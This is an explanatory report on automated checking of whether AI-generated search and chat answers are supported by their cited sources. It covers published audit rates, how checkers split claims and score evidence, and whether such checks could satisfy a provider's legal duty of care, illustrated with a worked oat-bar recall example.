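# Automated source-support checking of AI answers as a duty of care

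## What a source-support check is and what a duty of care requires

Search engines and chat assistants now answer many questions in their own words and attach links to web pages. A source-support checker is a program that takes one statement from such an answer (a claim) and the text of a source page, and returns a verdict or a score for whether the page supports the claim. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to other people. When a false answer hurts someone, a court or regulator may have to decide whether this duty required the company behind the answer to run a check first.

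Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries above its search results, may include roughly 2,200 wrong summaries a second. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) puts the figure at 16,000, but it applies an error rate of about 10% to all of Google's 5 trillion yearly searches, and most searches bring up no overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries brought one up. The lower estimate uses the same error rate and assumes that this share holds for all searches.

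### How a cited answer is made

A language model can answer from memory, using what it learned in training. For a retrieval-grounded answer, the system first fetches documents for the question, and the model writes from those. In Google's description for software developers, the model first determines whether a web search could improve the answer. If so, it generates and runs one or more queries, then uses the results to compose a reply. The service returns the reply with citations, each of which links a particular stretch of text to a web address. In Google's sample reply, the sentence about Spain winning Euro 2024 links to Al Jazeera, and the next sentence, about Spain's record fourth title, links to UEFA.

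One question may produce several searches. In an example from Google's guide for website owners, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might also search for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals.

An unsupported claim, one that the source contradicts or does not establish, can enter at almost any of these points. The model may not search at all. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies. OpenAI's model searched for 140 of them, and Anthropic's for 825. A search may also fetch the wrong page or an old one. When the model writes, it mixes the fetched text with its memory, so a detail from memory can end up beside an unrelated link.

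Amani and colleagues also split answers into single claims and looked for text supporting each one, in these tests and in conversations donated by users of the four companies' assistants. Between 30% and 46% of claims had support in the link directly after them. Some had support only in another link in the same answer. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims rested on pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. Upwards of 15% to 20% had no support in any of these pages, and those claims also scored lowest for factual accuracy. A checker that reads only the nearest link will therefore flag claims that another fetched page supports.

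### A recall of oat bars

Suppose someone asks an assistant about a food company's oat bars. The assistant answers that the company recalled its oat bars in March 2026 after twelve people fell ill, and it cites a page. On that page, the company says it recalled two batches as a precaution and has received no reports of illness.

The citation links to a real page about the right recall. Checking this has some value, but not much, because Amani and colleagues found that only 1–2% of citations had invented links. A program that only tested links would pass nearly every answer, including this one.

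A source-support checker tests a separate question, which is whether the source supports the claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition. A passage P supports a statement s if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s". Nobody who had read the company's notice would agree that, according to the notice, twelve people fell ill. They would readily agree that, according to the notice, the company recalled oat bars. A strict reader would object to the words "its oat bars", because the company recalled only two batches, but a relaxed reader might accept them. The definition allows for this by having the listener agree "with a chosen level of confidence", so someone has to decide how confident the listener must be.

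Their definition also requires the checker to supply any context a sentence depends on. The checker cannot judge "He was 25 years old" without knowing that "he" is George Harrison and that the sentence refers to the release of his first solo album. Even then, the source may give only his birth date and the album's release date, so the reader has to calculate his age.

A source can be relevant to a question without supporting the answer. The company's notice is the right page for the question, but it doesn't back the answer. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), which compares language models as citation checkers, scores relevance and support separately for this reason. The wording of its relevance question overlapped with that of its support question, and this was the most common reason the models disagreed about relevance. The exact question a provider gives a checker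 is therefore part of the check.

A cited page does not support a claim if it contradicts the claim or doesn't mention it. Here the notice contradicts the claim of twelve illnesses, but the claim would have been just as unsupported if the company had not mentioned illness at all. Xu and colleagues extracted 98,020 claims from AI Overviews and found that 4.1% conflicted with the cited pages. For a further 7.0%, the page text that the researchers could retrieve contained nothing that matched the claim.

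None of this settles whether the claim is true. If a hospital confirms the next day that twelve people did fall ill, the claim is true, but the notice still does not support it. If the assistant had instead faithfully repeated that no one fell ill, and the company was wrong, its claim would have been fully supported but false. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth out of their definition and treated the quality of the source as something to measure separately. The separation seems to hold in practice too. Xu and colleagues found that a cited site's credibility had little to do with whether it supported the claim, so citing better sites would not be enough to prevent unsupported claims.

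An answer may also be incomplete. Suppose the claim "The company recalled two batches as a precaution" is true and supported by the recall notice. If the notice also includes a warning that the batches contain undeclared nuts, the answer is accurate but dangerous to a reader with a nut allergy. A checker that goes claim by claim will not detect the omission, because it examines only the claims in the answer.

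### Counting a checker's mistakes

Checkers also make mistakes. The "double-check" button in Google's Gemini assistant looked for web pages similar to a statement in an answer. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) reprints Google's warning that the button might present a page as making a similar statement when the page contradicted it.

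Suppose 10 of 100 claims are unsupported. The base rate, the share that is unsupported before any check, is then 10%, close to Xu and colleagues' figure of 11.0% for AI Overviews. If a checker flags 8 of the 10 unsupported claims and passes the other 2, its miss rate is 20%. If it also flags 9 of the 90 supported claims, its false-alarm rate is 10%.

Plain accuracy is a poor summary of such a result, because a program that passed every claim without checking any would be correct on 90 of the 100. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims caught and the share of supported claims passed. The checker above scores 85%, the average of 80% and 90%, while the program that passes everything scores 50%, the same as a coin toss.

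Balanced accuracy still does not show how a checker's errors divide between missed unsupported claims and false alarms, which a court would want to know. A checker that catches 7 of the 10 unsupported claims and raises no false alarms scores 85%, but three unsupported claims reach the public. A checker that catches all 10 but wrongly flags 27 of the 90 supported claims also scores 85%, and the provider withholds or rewrites 27 good claims. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested two checkers with almost identical balanced accuracy, one of which missed 31.5% of unsupported answers and the other 5.9%.

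The chance that a flagged claim is actually unsupported depends on the base rate, which is the share of all checked claims that are unsupported. Our first checker raised 17 flags, of which 8, or about half, were correct. If the same checker, with the same error rates, is given 1,000 claims of which only 10 are unsupported, it still catches 8 but wrongly flags 99 of the 990 supported claims, so only about one flag in thirteen is correct.

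The base rate also depends on whether one counts claims or whole answers. If the 100 claims come from ten answers of ten claims each, the base rate for claims is 10% however the 10 unsupported claims are distributed. But if an answer counts as unsupported when any of its claims is, the base rate for answers is 10% when all 10 are in one answer and 100% when each answer contains one.

Many checkers return a score, and the provider picks the threshold above which a claim is flagged. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random unsupported claim gets a higher suspicion score than a random supported one. If two unsupported claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and three supported claims score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the unsupported claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs. The AUROC is therefore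 5/6, or about 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. The provider still has to choose a threshold, and a high AUROC does not excuse a bad choice. In this example, flagging everything above 0.7 misses one of the two unsupported claims and raises no false alarms, while flagging everything above 0.35 catches both but wrongly flags one of the three supported claims.

### What the law requires of a careful provider

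Most of the relevant law is tort law, the rules by which a person who suffers a wrongful injury can obtain a remedy from whoever caused it. The most common tort is negligence. According to the US Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the injured party, or plaintiff, must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty; that the defendant breached it, for instance by acting carelessly; that the plaintiff suffered an injury the law recognises; and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show both that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between the two was direct enough, normally because the defendant could have anticipated harm of that kind.

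In the oat bar example, it is not obvious that the provider owes anything to the bar maker, or to every reader. Schneier and Sanders see a possible precedent in the case of Air Canada, which had to honor a discount its chatbot had promised a customer, but that was a company talking to its own customer about its own fares. Wachter and colleagues searched European Union law for a general duty to tell the truth, found only limited duties in particular sectors, and proposed that legislators create a new one for providers of language models.

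To show breach, the plaintiff would argue that a reasonable provider would have compared the answer with the notice before publishing it. Causation depends on whether that check would have caught the error, since a checker with a 20% miss rate would let through one unsupported claim in five. As for damage, US courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic loss, such as the bar maker's lost sales, than for bodily injury or damaged property, so the reader with the nut allergy has the more conventional case. The bar maker might do better suing for defamation, a separate tort that covers false statements that harm someone's reputation.

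Unlike negligence, some forms of liability do not depend on fault. In US product liability, a buyer injured by a defective product need not prove that the seller was careless. Under such a rule, a provider could not avoid liability by showing that it had checked its answers against their sources, though the check might still save it money by preventing some injuries.

Proof of careful checking helps a defendant much less against an injunction than against a claim for damages. Damages are money for harm already done, while an injunction is a court order to stop doing something or not to do it again. In Germany the two rest on different provisions. Section 823 of the *German Civil Code (BGB)* gives compensation for injuries that someone inflicts intentionally or negligently. Section 1004, which does not require fault, lets the affected person sue for an injunction, as WILMap's *Civil Code*,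 a Stanford summary, explains. In May 2026 a publishing house obtained an injunction in Munich after an AI Overview had falsely linked it to subscription scams (LG München I, 2026). *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the ruling as holding Google directly liable.

### Three roles a check could play

People who propose that providers "should have to check" may have quite different rules in mind.

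The check could be a legal minimum, so that skipping it is itself a breach. American courts already treat many safety statutes this way. The *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010) is the American Law Institute's summary of the case law. Under section 14, a person who violates a statute without excuse is negligent if the statute is designed to prevent the type of accident the violation causes and the victim belongs to the class it protects. If a legislature required a source check on health answers and a provider skipped it, the allergic reader would still have to prove causation and damage, but not that skipping the check was careless. Section 15 excuses some violations, including those by a defendant who used reasonable care in trying to comply. This volume of the Restatement covers physical harm, so it is of little use to the bar maker.

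A weaker role for the check is as evidence of care. The provider shows the jury that it ran a recognised check, and the jury weighs that with everything else. Under New Mexico's model jury instruction *Ordinary care; evidence*, compliance with industry standards or government rules is evidence of ordinary care, but "it is not conclusive". The Restatement treats custom the same way, according to H2O's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*, part of an online casebook. Custom is not conclusive because an entire trade can be careless. Medicine is an exception, because professional custom sets the standard there. A provider that ran the check could therefore still lose, for example because the bar maker had written to complain and nobody at the company read the letter.

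The most generous role the law could give the check is a complete defence, which would defeat a claim if the check was run properly, even though the harm occurred. Legislatures sometimes grant such defences. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements*, a business has a defence to tort claims that poor security led to a breach of personal data if it maintains and follows a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised industry framework. The required scale of the programme depends on the size and resources of the business, the sensitivity of the information and the cost of the available tools. The defence works only if recognised frameworks exist for a business to follow.

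A legislature can adopt a rule of the first kind without the third, requiring the check but still holding the provider liable for a false answer that passed. Which role the check deserves, if any, depends on how reliably checkers catch the claims that injure people, how many sound answers they block, what it costs to run one on every answer a search engine publishes, and whether the injured person's complaint is really about a lack of care. The bar maker, for example, wants the sentence about the twelve people taken down and may not mind how careful the provider was.

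## How often AI answers in public use lack support in their sources

Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* describes the overviews as "built to surface information that is backed up by top web results". Two outside audits of AI Overviews in 2026 found that 11% and 33% of claims lacked support in the cited sources. Much of the difference between the two figures probably comes from how the auditors measured, and the same is true of audits of other assistants.

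### Correct answers with unsupported claims

In the spring of 2026, press reports put the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews at about 91%. The figure comes from an audit that Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, ran for the New York Times. Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test for language models, which has just over 4,000 hard factual questions with known answers. A program typed the questions into Google, captured the overviews and collected the passages they cited. Oumi then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check whether each overview answered the question correctly, and its own checker, HallOumi++, to check whether the cited passages supported each claim.

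Chandler (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews* that 85% of answers were correct when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote them and 91% after Google moved to Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that their links did not fully support rose from 37% in the Gemini 2 round to 56% in the Gemini 3 round, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. In Oumi's own account of the Gemini 3 round, 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported, and 67% of individual claims had support.

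The 91% figure measures only whether the overview answers the question correctly. If the question asks for a singer's birth year, an overview that gives the right year but adds the wrong birthplace still counts as correct.

Google said the study had "serious holes", The Decoder reports. A spokesperson objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. Google prefers its own fact-checked set, with about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about 3% of each other. This reasonably addresses the objection about wrong answers, but not the one about what people search for. The wrong answers also don't affect the support figures, because comparing an overview with its citations doesn't require an answer key.

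The text the checker read matters more for support. Google's links often point to a particular passage on a page. Oumi kept only overviews in which every citation pointed to a passage, and tested the claims against those passages. Suppose the oat bar company's notice mentions the two recalled batches in its second paragraph, but Google's link points to the first. Oumi's method would count the claim about two batches as unsupported, even though the full notice supports it.

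Xu and colleagues gave their checker, the general language model Grok 4.1 Fast, the full text of the cited pages that they could retrieve. Their 11.0% comes from trending searches, and more than a third of the resulting overviews were about sport. The checker could mark a claim as "vague", meaning that the source supports it only in broader terms. Xu and colleagues counted these claims, 4.4% of the total, as supported. Counting them as unsupported would raise the 11.0% to 15.4%.

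### News questions and disputed claims

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found a significant sourcing problem in 31% of AI answers to news questions, and at least one significant problem of any kind in 45%. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

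The 31% only approximates the share of unsupported answers, because the journalists marked answers down for giving no source at all as well as for citing sources that didn't support the claims. Missing sources were mainly a problem with Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall share drops to 18%. Each question also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users would do. And the journalists worked for news organisations, which are in dispute with AI companies over lost readers and unlicensed use of their articles.

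Still, many of the failures are ones a source-support checker should catch. Of the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly, 12% had a significant problem with a quotation. In one, ChatGPT attributed a remark by Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, to Volodymyr Zelensky, although the cited page named her as the speaker.

When the study came out, the EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue it on a rolling basis, but no second round seems to have followed. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covers an EBU event in July 2026, still cites the 2025 figures. Two newer projects are similar but measure other things. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of the questions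 by hand. Full Fact treats citing sources as one part of "transparency", which it grades alongside factuality, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

The other is a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and checked whether the AI answers were true, not whether their sources supported them. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

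Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) measured how well chat assistants' answers were supported by the pages they cited in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*. They chose 100 claims that fact-checkers had already examined, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters. They put each claim to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat in six wordings, three written as if by a user who wanted to verify the claim and three as if by one who already believed it. An open model, Llama 3.3 70B, then split the answers into single factual statements and compared each with the cited pages.

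The judging model found support for 82.8% of GPT-4o's statements, 84.5% of GPT-5's, 86.0% of Perplexity's and 74.1% of Qwen Chat's, and did not find support for the other 14% to 26%. The user's apparent belief changed these figures by little more than a percentage point at most. For each statement, the model saw only the five most relevant 500-character pieces of the cited text, so it could have missed support elsewhere. The study treated human grading as infeasible at this scale and relied on the model's good agreement with people in earlier work.

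### Links that lead nowhere

Some citations cannot be checked for support because the cited page does not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports testing 53,090 links from ten models and research agents. (A research agent runs many searches and writes a long report.) A program requested each address and, if no page came back, looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. It classed the link as dead if it found a copy and as invented if it did not.

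Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% of links did not work, and between 3% and 13% were invented. Research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that ran a simple search. The split between dead and invented links is approximate, since a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented. These rates are higher than the 1–2% that Amani and colleagues found. One reason may be that many of the ten systems were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

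Broken links are also the easiest of these failures to repair. Rao and colleagues gave three models an 83-line program for testing links and let them replace the bad ones. The share of broken links fell below 1% for all three, including a drop from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. The base rates below therefore exclude broken links.

### Why an average would mislead

| Audit | Questions | Unit | Grader | Share that failed |
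|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi | Hard factual questions | Claim | HallOumi++ | 33% |
| The Decoder, on the same audit | Hard factual questions | Correct answer | HallOumi++ | 56% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Claim | Grok 4.1 Fast | 11% |
| Vykopal and colleagues | Fact-checked claims | Factual statement | Llama 3.3 70B | 14–26% |
| EBU | News questions | Answer | Journalists | 31% |
| Rao and colleagues | Research questions | Link | Link-testing program | 3–13% invented |

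The mean of the last column would not be meaningful, partly because some of the rates count claims and others count answers. The overviews Xu and colleagues studied contained about 13 claims each. If the 11% of claims that were unsupported were distributed at random, about 78% of overviews would contain at least one. If they were concentrated in as few overviews as possible, only about 11% would.

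Oumi's figures suggest that unsupported claims cluster in some overviews. If a third of claims were unsupported at random, only about 13% of five-claim answers would be fully supported. But 44% of the correct overviews were fully supported, so either the unsupported claims clustered or these overviews were very short.

The choice of questions can also change a rate several-fold. Excluding sourcing problems, the EBU's journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. The assistants and grading criteria were the same. The assistants struggled most with fast-moving stories and with topics that mix fact and opinion.

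Errors by the checker also affect the published rates, since Oumi, Xu and colleagues, and Vykopal and colleagues all measured support automatically. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and an auditor uses the checker from the earlier example, with a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The checker correctly flags 40 of the 50 unsupported claims and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 supported ones, so the auditor reports a rate of 13.5% when the true rate is 5%.

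Two of the teams tested their checkers by hand. Oumi, which has a commercial interest in HallOumi++ performing well, reports 0% false positives and about 3% false negatives in a sample of only 25 overviews. Xu and colleagues had two people review 100 verdicts. The reviewers disagreed with only two verdicts, both of which were too lenient. Leniency matters because the checker passed 89% of all claims. If 5% of those were unsupported, the overall share of unsupported claims would be more than 15% instead of 11%.

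Some claims that the checker marked as missing from the sources may have had support on social media pages, which the researchers did not retrieve. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram alone made up almost 13% of the citations. The reviewers would have missed such errors because they read the same retrieved text as the checker.

### Base rates for later calculations

A defensible range for the share of single claims that lack support in their sources is 5% to 25%, with 10% as the central figure. The low end is close to the 4.1% of claims that conflicted with the cited pages in Xu and colleagues' audit. The audit's total rate of unsupported claims would be 4.1% if every claim the checker could not find in the sources had support in text it never saw. The high end is close to Qwen Chat's 26%. Oumi's 33% is outside the range because it comes from unusually hard questions and from checking claims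 against cited passages instead of whole pages.

The evidence on whole answers is thinner, and the narrowest range it supports is about 15% to 55%. The low end comes from the results for Copilot and Perplexity in the EBU study, and the high end from Oumi's figure of 56% for correct overviews. A central figure of 30% is close to the EBU's overall result, though some of the answers counted in that result gave no source at all.

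These rates describe answers as the public sees them, after any checks the providers already run, so an additional check would start from these rates. Google, for example, has published a guide for website owners, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, on how it checks that responses and links are accurate. Newer models may not lower the rates. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems of any kind fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, but in Oumi's audit, support got worse as accuracy improved.

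These unsupported claims are most likely to cause bodily harm when they concern health, medicines or food. About two thirds of Xu and colleagues' searches concerned sport or entertainment, where a wrong date seldom hurts anyone. Health accounted for only 0.5% of the searches and 74 of the 7,583 overviews, so the 11% figure is almost no evidence about health answers. Medicine was a weak field in Rao and colleagues' tests of links, where 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's medical links did not work, compared with 4.0% of its mathematics links.

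Wrong answers to questions about money, benefits and legal rights are likely to cause financial loss. Full Fact found chatbots presenting outdated policies as current and rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

The answers that damage reputations come from searches for a particular person or company. Few people look up the bar maker on a given day, so an audit of trending searches would probably miss it. Answers about little-known subjects may also be worse than average. In Vykopal and colleagues' test, the pages that GPT-4o cited supported 86% of its statements on US politics but only 75% of those on local matters.

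## How a checker turns an answer and its sources into a verdict

Most checkers split an answer into claims, select source text, score how well the text supports each claim and combine the scores into a verdict on the whole answer. The provider then has to act on the answers that fail. Choices made at each stage of checking can change the verdict, so two providers could both truthfully say that they check their answers against sources and still reach opposite verdicts on the same answer.

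The earlier oat bar answer said, "The company recalled its oat bars in March 2026 after twelve people fell ill." Suppose the company's page is headed "Customer notice, 9 March 2026" and reads, "We have recalled two batches of our oat bars as a precaution. We have received no reports of illness."

### Splitting the answer into claims

The simplest method treats every sentence as one claim. Google sells businesses a checker that does this. According to Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, a sentence counts as supported only if the source supports all of it. In one example, about the film Titanic, the sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" fails because of Pitt, although Winslet did star in the film. The oat bar answer is a single sentence, so it would fail as a whole. That verdict is correct, but the provider doesn't learn which part is wrong.

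A checker can also wrongly pass a long sentence because the source supports part of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lists this as a recurring error of its own system.

Many checkers therefore split sentences further. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, used a language model to break medical answers into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "ibuprofen", "may cause" and "GI bleeding". A fine splitter might turn the oat bar answer into these claims:

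1. The company recalled its oat bars.
2. The company recalled its oat bars in March 2026.
3. Twelve people fell ill.

The third claim leaves out context from the answer, where the twelve people apparently fell ill from the oat bars before the recall. If the search had also fetched a news story about twelve wedding guests falling ill, that story would support the claim as written. The splitter has to restore the context, for example by writing "Twelve people fell ill from the company's oat bars before the recall."

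Pronouns need the same treatment. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes tools that work out what a pronoun refers to and others that ask a language model to add the missing context. Google Cloud's checker passes the sentence "It was released in 1997", so the checker must somehow connect "it" with the film. But the passage it cites describes the sinking of the ship in 1912 and gives no release date, while the other passage in the example does give one. The mismatch may only be a slip in the documentation.

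A language model that rewrites a claim may also correct it without flagging the change, so the checker tests a better claim than the one the public reads. For this reason, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, instructed their model to copy the answer's wording. However, copying leaves pronouns unresolved and does not supply missing context. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tries to avoid choosing between rewriting and copying by using small pieces of the claim to find evidence, then scoring that evidence against the full original claim.

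The splitter also filters out text that does not need checking. Google Cloud's checker reasonably skips "Here is what I found." But if a splitter misses a real claim, no later stage can recover it. Ji and colleagues left one language model out of their main comparison partly because it yielded only 1.19 claims per answer, compared with 3 to 5 for the others.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting a claim into smaller ones improved results when each smaller claim had its own matching evidence. When the evidence was coarser and the verdicts on the smaller claims were unreliable, splitting could leave results unchanged or make them worse.

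### Choosing the evidence

The checker can read the cited passage, the whole cited page, or everything the search fetched. As in Oumi's audit, a checker that reads only the passage may mark a claim as unsupported when the rest of the page supports it.

*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) illustrates how much this choice can matter, though it concerns reasoning problems, not web answers. People named the premises behind each step of their reasoning. In 230 cases, the step did not follow from the named premises, but in 191 of these (83%) it did follow from the problem's full set of premises. A reader who clicks a link and finds no support there has a fair complaint even if another source supports the claim. But a court deciding whether the provider published something baseless should take that other support into account.

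Reading everything has the opposite risk. Suppose the search also fetched a forum post claiming that the oat bars made twelve people ill. A checker that looks for support anywhere will find it in the post and pass the claim, even though the notice cited in the answer contradicts it. A checker with only two verdicts has to either pass or fail a claim when the sources disagree. The instructions in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) provide a separate verdict, "conflicting", for cases where some passages establish a claim, others contradict it and nothing resolves the disagreement.

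Some systems shorten the fetched pages before the language model writes its answer. The checker's verdict can then depend on whether it is given the shortened text or the original. In *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mody (2026) had a language model answer 944 factual questions from summaries that were on average 8% as long as the retrieved passages. An entailment model, a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, then checked the claims in the answers. It found 17% of the claims unsupported when it compared them with the summaries, and 88% when it compared them with the sentences in the original passages that Mody had traced the summaries back to.

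The 88% is probably much too high as an estimate of invented claims. The tracing covered only the ten source snippets closest in wording to each summary, and a single snippet had to support the summary text alone. On average it found a match for only 41% of the summary text. The entailment model was also strict, since it rejected 44% of claims even when the answers came from the full passages. Nobody compared its verdicts with human ones. Still, for methods that shortened the text by copying whole sentences and recording where they came from, the gap between the two checks almost vanished, and the rate was 46% against either text.

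In the oat bar example, such a gap can arise if the system summarises the notice as "Company recalls oat bars after illness reports". The answer agrees with this summary fairly well, so a check against the summary can't detect the error made in summarising the page. Microsoft's *VeriTrail* addresses this by tracing a claim back through each intermediate text towards the original source.

### Scoring a claim against several passages

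Write s(c, p) for the score that a checker gives claim c when it reads passage p, from 0 for no support to 1 for full support. When there are several passages, a common rule takes the highest score:

S(c) = max over all passages p of s(c, p)

The claim passes if S(c) is at least some threshold t. Google Cloud's default threshold for citing a passage is 0.6. With invented but plausible scores, the oat bar claims might come out as follows:

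| Claim | Heading alone | Text alone | Highest score | Both read together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company recalled its oat bars | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The company recalled its oat bars in March 2026 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Twelve people fell ill from the oat bars before the recall | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

At a threshold of 0.6, the rule correctly passes the first claim and fails the third. It also fails the second, which is a false alarm. The date appears only in the heading and the recall only in the text, so neither passage supports the claim alone and the maximum stays low, although anyone who read both would accept the claim.

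Claims like this may be common in some fields. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, report that 99.2% of the questions in their biomedical test set required information from more than one passage. (This concerns whole answers. A single claim within one may still rest on a single passage.)

When a claim depends on several passages together, a small checking model may be unable to read them all at once because its input length is limited. Mody's entailment model cut its input off at 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. Testing every pair of passages takes a lot of computation, since 200 passages, the most that Google Cloud's checker accepts, make 19,900 pairs. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) uses a language model to look for two documents that together establish what neither does alone. Oukelmoun and colleagues instead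 divide the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces and test the claim against each of the 31 pieces, so at least one test covers the whole document.

Taking the maximum also ignores contradictions, because a low score for one passage can't cancel a high score for another. Oukelmoun and colleagues therefore find the piece that most strongly supports the claim and the piece that most strongly contradicts it, and subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of support. If the forum post supports the claim about the twelve people with a probability of 0.90 and the notice contradicts it with a probability of 0.95, the result is −0.05 and the claim fails.

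### What produces the score

Entailment models are the smallest kind of checker in common use. They return three probabilities that add up to 1: that the passage supports the claim, that it contradicts the claim, and that it is neutral. Oukelmoun and colleagues used one with 435 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as the language models that did the splitting. Despite their size, entailment models suit the task much better than measures of text similarity. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) points out that a similarity measure rates "30 killed" and "47 killed" as close, and that telling them apart requires a model with a separate verdict for contradiction.

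MiniCheck is also small, but its developers trained it specifically to compare claims with documents. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested a version that can read up to 2,048 tokens. That version worked well on a set of long answers for which a general entailment model did little better than chance.

An LLM judge is a general language model instructed to decide whether a source supports a claim. It can read long pages and combine information from different parts of them. Its instructions also set the standard of support, which varies a great deal. *CLATTER* (2025) tells the judge to break a claim into its smallest parts and reject the claim if the document contradicts or fails to mention any of them. *From Evidence to Judgment* tells the judge to "be generous" and accept partial support. The claim that the company recalled "its oat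 bars" would probably fail under the first standard and pass under the second. A court would therefore need to see the prompt to know which standard a provider's LLM judge applied.

Even researchers who want a fair comparison can give two checkers different instructions by mistake. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, do Rosario and Atef (2026) compared an LLM judge with another kind of checker. Before publishing, they found that only one of the two had instructions to reject claims with wrong names, so they corrected the prompt and ran the LLM judge again.

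The other checker was jev, a decision model. Decision models return one of a few fixed verdicts with a probability and no written reasoning. Liu and colleagues tested five of them and flagged an answer when the probability that it contained an error was above 0.5. A provider that wants a stricter check can lower that threshold.

This is harder with some LLM judges. Do Rosario and Atef could not get probabilities for the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, because the company doesn't expose them. A provider can ask such a model to state how confident it is, but the stated figure need not match the probability with which the model chose its verdict. With models that do expose their probabilities, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, show how to obtain a score. They ask whether the source supports the claim and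 calculate

P(support) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. Only a comparison with human verdicts could establish whether the model is right three times out of four when it gives that score.

A provider can also combine two kinds of checker, with a cheap one deciding the easy claims and passing uncertain ones to a more expensive one. In do Rosario and Atef's test, combining jev and Astra this way matched Astra's overall accuracy at a lower cost. Passing the same share of claims to Astra at random did too, so jev's stated confidence was not much use for deciding which claims to pass on.

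### Why "not contradicted" is a weaker test than "supported"

If a checker labels each claim as supported, contradicted or neutral, the provider has to decide what to do with neutral claims, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. If the checker flags only contradictions, all neutral claims pass.

In March 2026, Bal and Puhan had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, answer 250 biomedical questions using passages from one of five search methods, then answer them again without any passages. The evaluation tool DeepEval scored the answers for "faithfulness" to the retrieved text. Answers with sources scored between 0.893 and 0.902, depending on the search method, while answers without sources scored 0.978.

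Bal and Puhan describe faithfulness as a measure of whether the passages support every claim, but they explain that DeepEval actually checks for claims that contradict the passages. The answers without sources had no passages to contradict, but they should have scored close to zero on a test for support. They were not good answers either, scoring 0.287 for relevance to the question, while answers with sources scored at least 0.658.

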